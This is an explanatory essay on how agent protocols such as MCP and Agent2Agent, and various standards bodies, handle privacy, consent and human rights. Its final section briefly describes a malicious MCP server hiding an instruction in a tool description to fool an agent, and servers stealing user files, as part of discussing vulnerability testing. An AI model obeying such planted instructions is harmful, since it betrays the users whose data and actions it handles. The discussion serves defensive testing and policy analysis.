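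Maintainer seats belong to individuals, so a company can't automatically replace an engineer who leaves. But maintainers still have employers. Clare Liguori, for example, who became a core maintainer in April 2026, works on tools for AI agents at Amazon Web Services.

Anyone may comment on the Model Context Protocol on GitHub or join the project's public chat, but a participant has to write a proposal to change the protocol. The project's *SEP Guidelines* require each proposal to have a sponsor, usually a working group and occasionally the core maintainers. The core maintainers then decide whether to accept it. The author also needs a working prototype, so a digital rights group that wanted a stronger consent rule would need a programmer.

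The group would also have to time its work around the release schedule. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets the next version for 30 March 2027, with another every six months. In a normal cycle, maintainers stop accepting new features two and a half months before release. In the last month they accept only critical security fixes and repairs to defects that would block the release. Someone who found a privacy problem at that stage would have to persuade the maintainers that the fix qualified, or wait for the next version.

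### Security has a heading and privacy does not

Every Model Context Protocol proposal must state its security implications, or state that there are none. The template has no heading for privacy or human rights. As with early RFCs, a compulsory heading doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In the proposal that set up the project's governance, the security section reads "N/A". Yet that proposal gave the lead maintainers administrator access to all the project's infrastructure, so anyone who stole one of their passwords could do a lot of damage.

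MCP has a safeguard that the IETF doesn't normally require. Before a proposal that changes the protocol's behaviour becomes final, contributors must either test every "must" and "should" in its specification or document why they haven't. The proposal's reference software must also pass the test scenario. This makes vague requirements harder to approve, though it doesn't check the products that companies later sell.

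The project also has a Security Interest Group, which anyone can join. According to its Model Context Protocol charter, the group examines reported threats and passes them to the group responsible. Its listed tasks include modelling attacks and setting requirements for audit records, but none concern privacy or human rights. The tasks also do not include approving or blocking proposals, so the group has less power than the IETF's security area directors.

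Security concerns have changed what Model Context Protocol (MCP) software must do. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that when a login response names the server that issued it, apps must now check that server's identity. Apps also must not reuse one login server's credentials at another. These rules make it harder for an attacker who controls one login server to gain access granted by another.

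Outsiders have also reviewed the protocol's security. In March 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) described nearly 40 threats in 12 categories. It reported that researchers had found several critical vulnerabilities and that some systems built with MCP had already leaked data. It proposed defences for each threat, but many of these defences are for companies that deploy MCP and don't require changes to the protocol.

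### Three human rights questions for the current specification

MCP isn't an IETF protocol, but the human rights questions in RFC 9620 apply to it fairly easily, including those about consent, signals to intermediaries and logs.

Grover and ten Oever ask what consent a protocol requires before it exposes personal data. The June 2026 draft of the current Model Context Protocol specification addresses this with the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". A host is the app that the patient uses. But under the specification's rules, "must" has its technical force only in capital letters, and here it is in lower case.

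The same text says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommends that developers build consent into their apps. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) likewise says there "should" always be a human who can refuse a tool call. An app could therefore book the patient's test without asking and still conform. The clinic's server can reply that it needs more information from the patient, but only after it has received the request.

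The concession is correct, since an app could always falsely report that the patient had agreed. But a standard can require things that it can't enforce. TLS 1.3 requires temporary keys even though a browser can't check that the server deletes them. MCP's maintainers could write that apps "MUST" ask before using tools that send personal data, and testers could then check whether an app asks.

They already use such wording when a missing consent step would give an attacker access. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) covers servers that act as go-betweens for other services. An attacker can sometimes trick such a server into giving away a user's access, so some of these servers must obtain the user's consent for each newly registered app before they forward a login request.

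Consent is even harder to define when no user is present. In November 2026 the Model Context Protocol blog described a draft extension for sending files. The app asks the user before it sends a file. If no user is present, "agent policy" determines whether the file may be sent, and a patient might reasonably want to know who wrote that policy.

The second question is whether a protocol exposes information that intermediaries could read and use to treat some traffic differently. Grover and ten Oever advise designers to avoid exposing such information unless it clearly benefits end users, and to document its implications for human rights.

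The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) adds several headers, the parts of a web message that routing equipment reads first. The proposal for them explains that companies had to open and read each message to decide which of their machines should handle it. Apps now copy into headers the type of request and the name of the tool or address of the document that the agent wants. A server can mark further inputs for copying, such as a clinic's branch.

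HTTPS encrypts headers too, so the patient's internet provider can't normally read them. But equipment that decrypts the traffic, such as an employer's security gateway, can read them, and so can the logging systems behind it. The Agentic AI Foundation promotes the headers as a way to apply policies without inspecting the body of a message. An employer could use the same feature to block calls to a trade union's tools.

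In the proposal's security section, the proposers warned server developers not to mark passwords or personal data for copying, and the current specification includes that warning. Requiring a security section therefore put a privacy protection into the specification, although the protection is only a recommendation and the proposers wrote it themselves.

But their warning covers only the optional inputs. Apps also have to copy tool names and document addresses. A tool name like "book_hiv_test" reveals that the patient is booking an HIV test, and a document's address might contain the patient's name. An outside reviewer could ask for one more sentence advising developers to keep sensitive information out of both. Gould accepted this kind of specific request more readily than Grover's general warnings about censorship.

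The third question is whether a specification identifies sensitive data that the protocol logs and how long anyone needs to keep it. The tools specification recommends that apps log tool use for audits, but it doesn't identify which of these records are sensitive or set a time limit for keeping them. Its closest provision is non-binding advice on temporary records such as shopping baskets. It advises developers to state in the tool's description how long a basket lasts, so that the AI model can see this, but doesn't advise them to tell the user.

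A short retention limit could sometimes hurt the patient, because the log might be the only proof that the agent booked the wrong test. A reviewer could reasonably ask the maintainers to recommend a default retention period and give the user access to the log.

| Question | What the text answers | What it leaves to developers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Someone should be able to refuse a tool call | Whether and how the app asks | A binding duty to ask before sending personal data |
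| Signals | Which details go into headers, with a warning about sensitive inputs | Which optional inputs to expose | A similar warning about tool names and document addresses |
| Logs | Apps should record tool use | What to record and who may read it | Which records are sensitive and when to delete them |

In 2026, MCP dropped its sessions and the session IDs that went with them, mainly to make servers easier to run on cloud infrastructure. The change also satisfies another of Grover and ten Oever's questions, which asks whether a protocol could work without keeping track of a session. Protocols that can do this tend to work better over poor connections. The change shows that a specification can come closer to a human rights guideline without anyone having consulted it.

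### Agent2Agent and the US government

Agent2Agent lets an AI agent publish a description of its skills so that other agents can send it tasks. Google announced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Anyone can comment on the specification through GitHub, but the project began with a steering committee of people from eight large technology companies. Unlike MCP, it openly gave companies a place in its governance. This makes their influence easier to see but gives patients and other users no more say.

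Agent2Agent is harder to review for privacy because it lets agents cooperate without revealing how they work internally. If the patient's assistant passes the booking to a travel agent's AI, that agent may consult a third one. Grover and ten Oever ask what each participant in a protocol can learn. A reviewer can answer this for a single message, but the specification doesn't show where the information goes next.

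Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish drafts, invite anyone to comment and then decide on the text. NIST has no voting members, and compliance with its texts is usually voluntary. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards that focuses on security, identifying agents and making them work together.

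NIST has covered human rights before, in its 2023 framework for managing AI risk, which lists harm to a person's civil liberties among the harms to consider. But in July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. Commenters can't veto such an instruction. Because a government agency doesn't need consensus, it can commit to a value faster than a committee that does, and can drop that commitment just as quickly after an election.

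### Preferences about AI at the IETF and W3C

The IETF set up a working group in 2025 to give websites a way to state whether AI companies may use their content, for example to train models. A site would put its preference in a header or in robots.txt, a file that automated visitors are supposed to read. The group is subject to the IETF's usual rules on comments, consensus and security sections.

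Like Do Not Track, the signal works only if the companies that receive it comply, because the working group's charter left out technical enforcement. Publishers will probably need a law requiring companies to honor it, as California has for Global Privacy Control.

A rights reviewer would also have to consider people other than publishers. If a publisher refuses all use of its site by AI, a blind reader's AI assistant may no longer be able to summarise the site. The group therefore has to distinguish between kinds of use, and every distinction favours some companies and users over others.

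Participants can also bring agent protocols to the IETF directly. In 2026 Mohiuddin posted an Internet-Draft on MCP's vulnerabilities, but MCP's maintainers are not required to respond to it.

W3C has a community group on agent protocols, and another has worked on a way for websites to offer tools to an agent in the browser. Anyone can join a community group without paying for W3C membership, but the group's reports are not W3C standards and don't have to go through horizontal review. A browser company may already have shipped a feature by the time privacy reviewers see the document describing it, as happened with the feature that let websites read a device's battery status.

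### From patients' values to requirements

Organisations that build AI can also follow standards for their own procedures. IEEE 7000, which the IEEE published in 2021, describes how to take ethical concerns into account while designing a system. For the clinic's booking agent, its procedure would run roughly like this:

1. The project team describes what the agent will do, where people will use it and whom it could affect.
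2. The team asks patients, staff and others which values are at stake. They consider the system's benefits and harms, its effects on people's character, and the duties people have to one another.
3. Together they rank the values. The patients might put discretion above speed.
4. The team turns each important value into a requirement, for example that nobody outside the clinic can learn which test a patient booked.
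5. Engineers look for ways in which the system could fail that requirement, and change the design. They might rename the tool "book_appointment" so that the header no longer gives the test away.

Throughout, the team keeps records that link each feature to the value behind it. A later reviewer can then see why the tool has a dull name and object if someone wants to change the name.

The weakness of the IEEE 7000 procedure is that the organisation runs it. The organisation chooses which patients to consult, and its managers can decide that speed matters more than privacy. The standard doesn't set a minimum level of privacy, so two clinics could both follow it and end up with very different systems.

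There is little evidence that the procedure has been used. At a UN event in July 2025, Karen McCabe of IEEE said that Vienna had adopted the organisation's broader framework, "Ethically Aligned Design", as part of its digital strategy, according to Digital Watch's *Embedding Human Rights in AI Standards* (2025). A city's adoption of a framework is weak evidence that any product changed. The most useful evidence would compare designs before and after a team followed the procedure.

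ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. It covers when to do an assessment, whom to involve and what to record, including foreseeable misuse. It complements ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the European Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 42005 consists of recommendations, so the clinic could use it to record that its cloud provider can read tool names, accept the risk and leave the names unchanged. The standard is also too new for there to be much evidence on whether such assessments change anything. If companies treat the assessment as a form to fill in after the design is finished, it will probably have as little effect as the early security sections in RFCs did.

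### What the UN asked for and what the standards bodies promised

In 2023 the UN human rights office reported to the Human Rights Council on technical standards for new digital technologies. It urged standards bodies to commit to human rights, make their work more transparent, help civil society and people from poorer countries take part, and examine how standards could affect rights.

By July 2025 the office had turned the last request into a procedure. Peggy Hicks, one of its directors, described four steps: identify the risks, build the findings into the development of the standard, track whether the measures work, and tell people how the body has dealt with the effects. Applying these steps to MCP's headers would mean noticing that document addresses can contain names, adding a warning, checking what servers expose and publishing the results. The reviews at the IETF and ICANN omitted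 the second and third steps more often than the others.

At the same event, Tomas Lamanauskas of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) said that the ITU had more than 400 standards on AI and that its member states had begun to mention human rights in the resolutions that govern its work. He admitted that these mentions seemed a small thing, but thought they showed an emerging consensus. The ITU had also surveyed the leaders of its study groups, was comparing the practices of other standards bodies and was preparing courses on human rights for its committees.

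These activities go further than a promise, but none of the measures Lamanauskas listed would require a study group to answer questions about rights before it approved a standard. A delegate could take the course, agree with all of it and still approve a draft that nobody has checked for rights problems.

ISO, IEC and the ITU issued a joint statement at their AI standards summit in Seoul in December 2025. They committed to consider both the social and technical sides of AI, deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other, include a wider range of participants and help build expertise. The commitment on human rights is the most relevant and also the weakest, because an organisation can deepen its understanding for years without changing a draft. A stronger commitment would have named a stage at which someone checks the text and a person who can send it back for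 revision.

The statement also doesn't bind the people who write MCP or Agent2Agent. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research organisation, told the July event that the institute's database listed more than 250 AI standards in development, and urged people to consider which ones companies would adopt. Advocates who follow the UN process may gain a hearing at ISO, but two lead maintainers on GitHub decide how much an agent must ask its user.

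### When testers can reproduce a failure

Safety reviewers have an advantage if they can demonstrate a failure to a system's designers. Mohiuddin built a scanner that tests running MCP servers for known weaknesses, and tried it on servers built to contain them. This was an easy test because Mohiuddin also wrote the servers, but anyone who doubts a result can run the scanner again. Mohiuddin's draft also cites separate research in which attacks often succeeded against servers in real use.

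Grover could not demonstrate the harm he saw in the verification code, because he was warning about what future officials might choose to do. But if a tester shows that a malicious server can steal a user's files, the protocol's authors can dispute whose job it is to prevent the theft, but not whether it can happen. The battery research worked for the same reason.

Some rights problems are just as easy to demonstrate. A reviewer can show that MCP's headers can reveal a medical test by making a booking and reading the header. But many safety questions, particularly those about an AI model's judgement, have no test that everybody accepts.

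Testing is difficult partly because models don't always respond the same way to the same input. Suppose a malicious server hides an instruction in a tool's description, and the instruction fools an agent in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries it 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing no failure. The tester needs 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The result may also change when the developer updates the model, even if the protocol stays the same.

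The tester still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. A working group can agree that a password must never leak, but a failure rate of 2% might be tolerable for an agent that sorts holiday photos and far too high for one that handles prescriptions. MCP's maintainers don't know which kind of agent someone will build with it.

Testing whether an agent asks for permission often enough is even harder. The tools specification recommends confirmation prompts, and a tester can count them. But if an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and asks about each one, its user will soon start clicking "yes" without reading. If it asks only about important calls, someone has to define "important". A clinic booking may matter more to a patient than a large payment, but a bank would probably rank the payment higher.

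McCabe described the same problem at IEEE, where people from different backgrounds have to agree on how to turn broad principles into requirements engineers can measure. Caitlin Kraft-Buchman of the advocacy group Women at the Table presented a partial solution, a set of tests that her organisation had run on five AI models. The tests cover privacy, due process, non-discrimination, social protection and health. They make a model's answers repeatable enough to debate, but a standards committee would still have to agree on which answers should pass.
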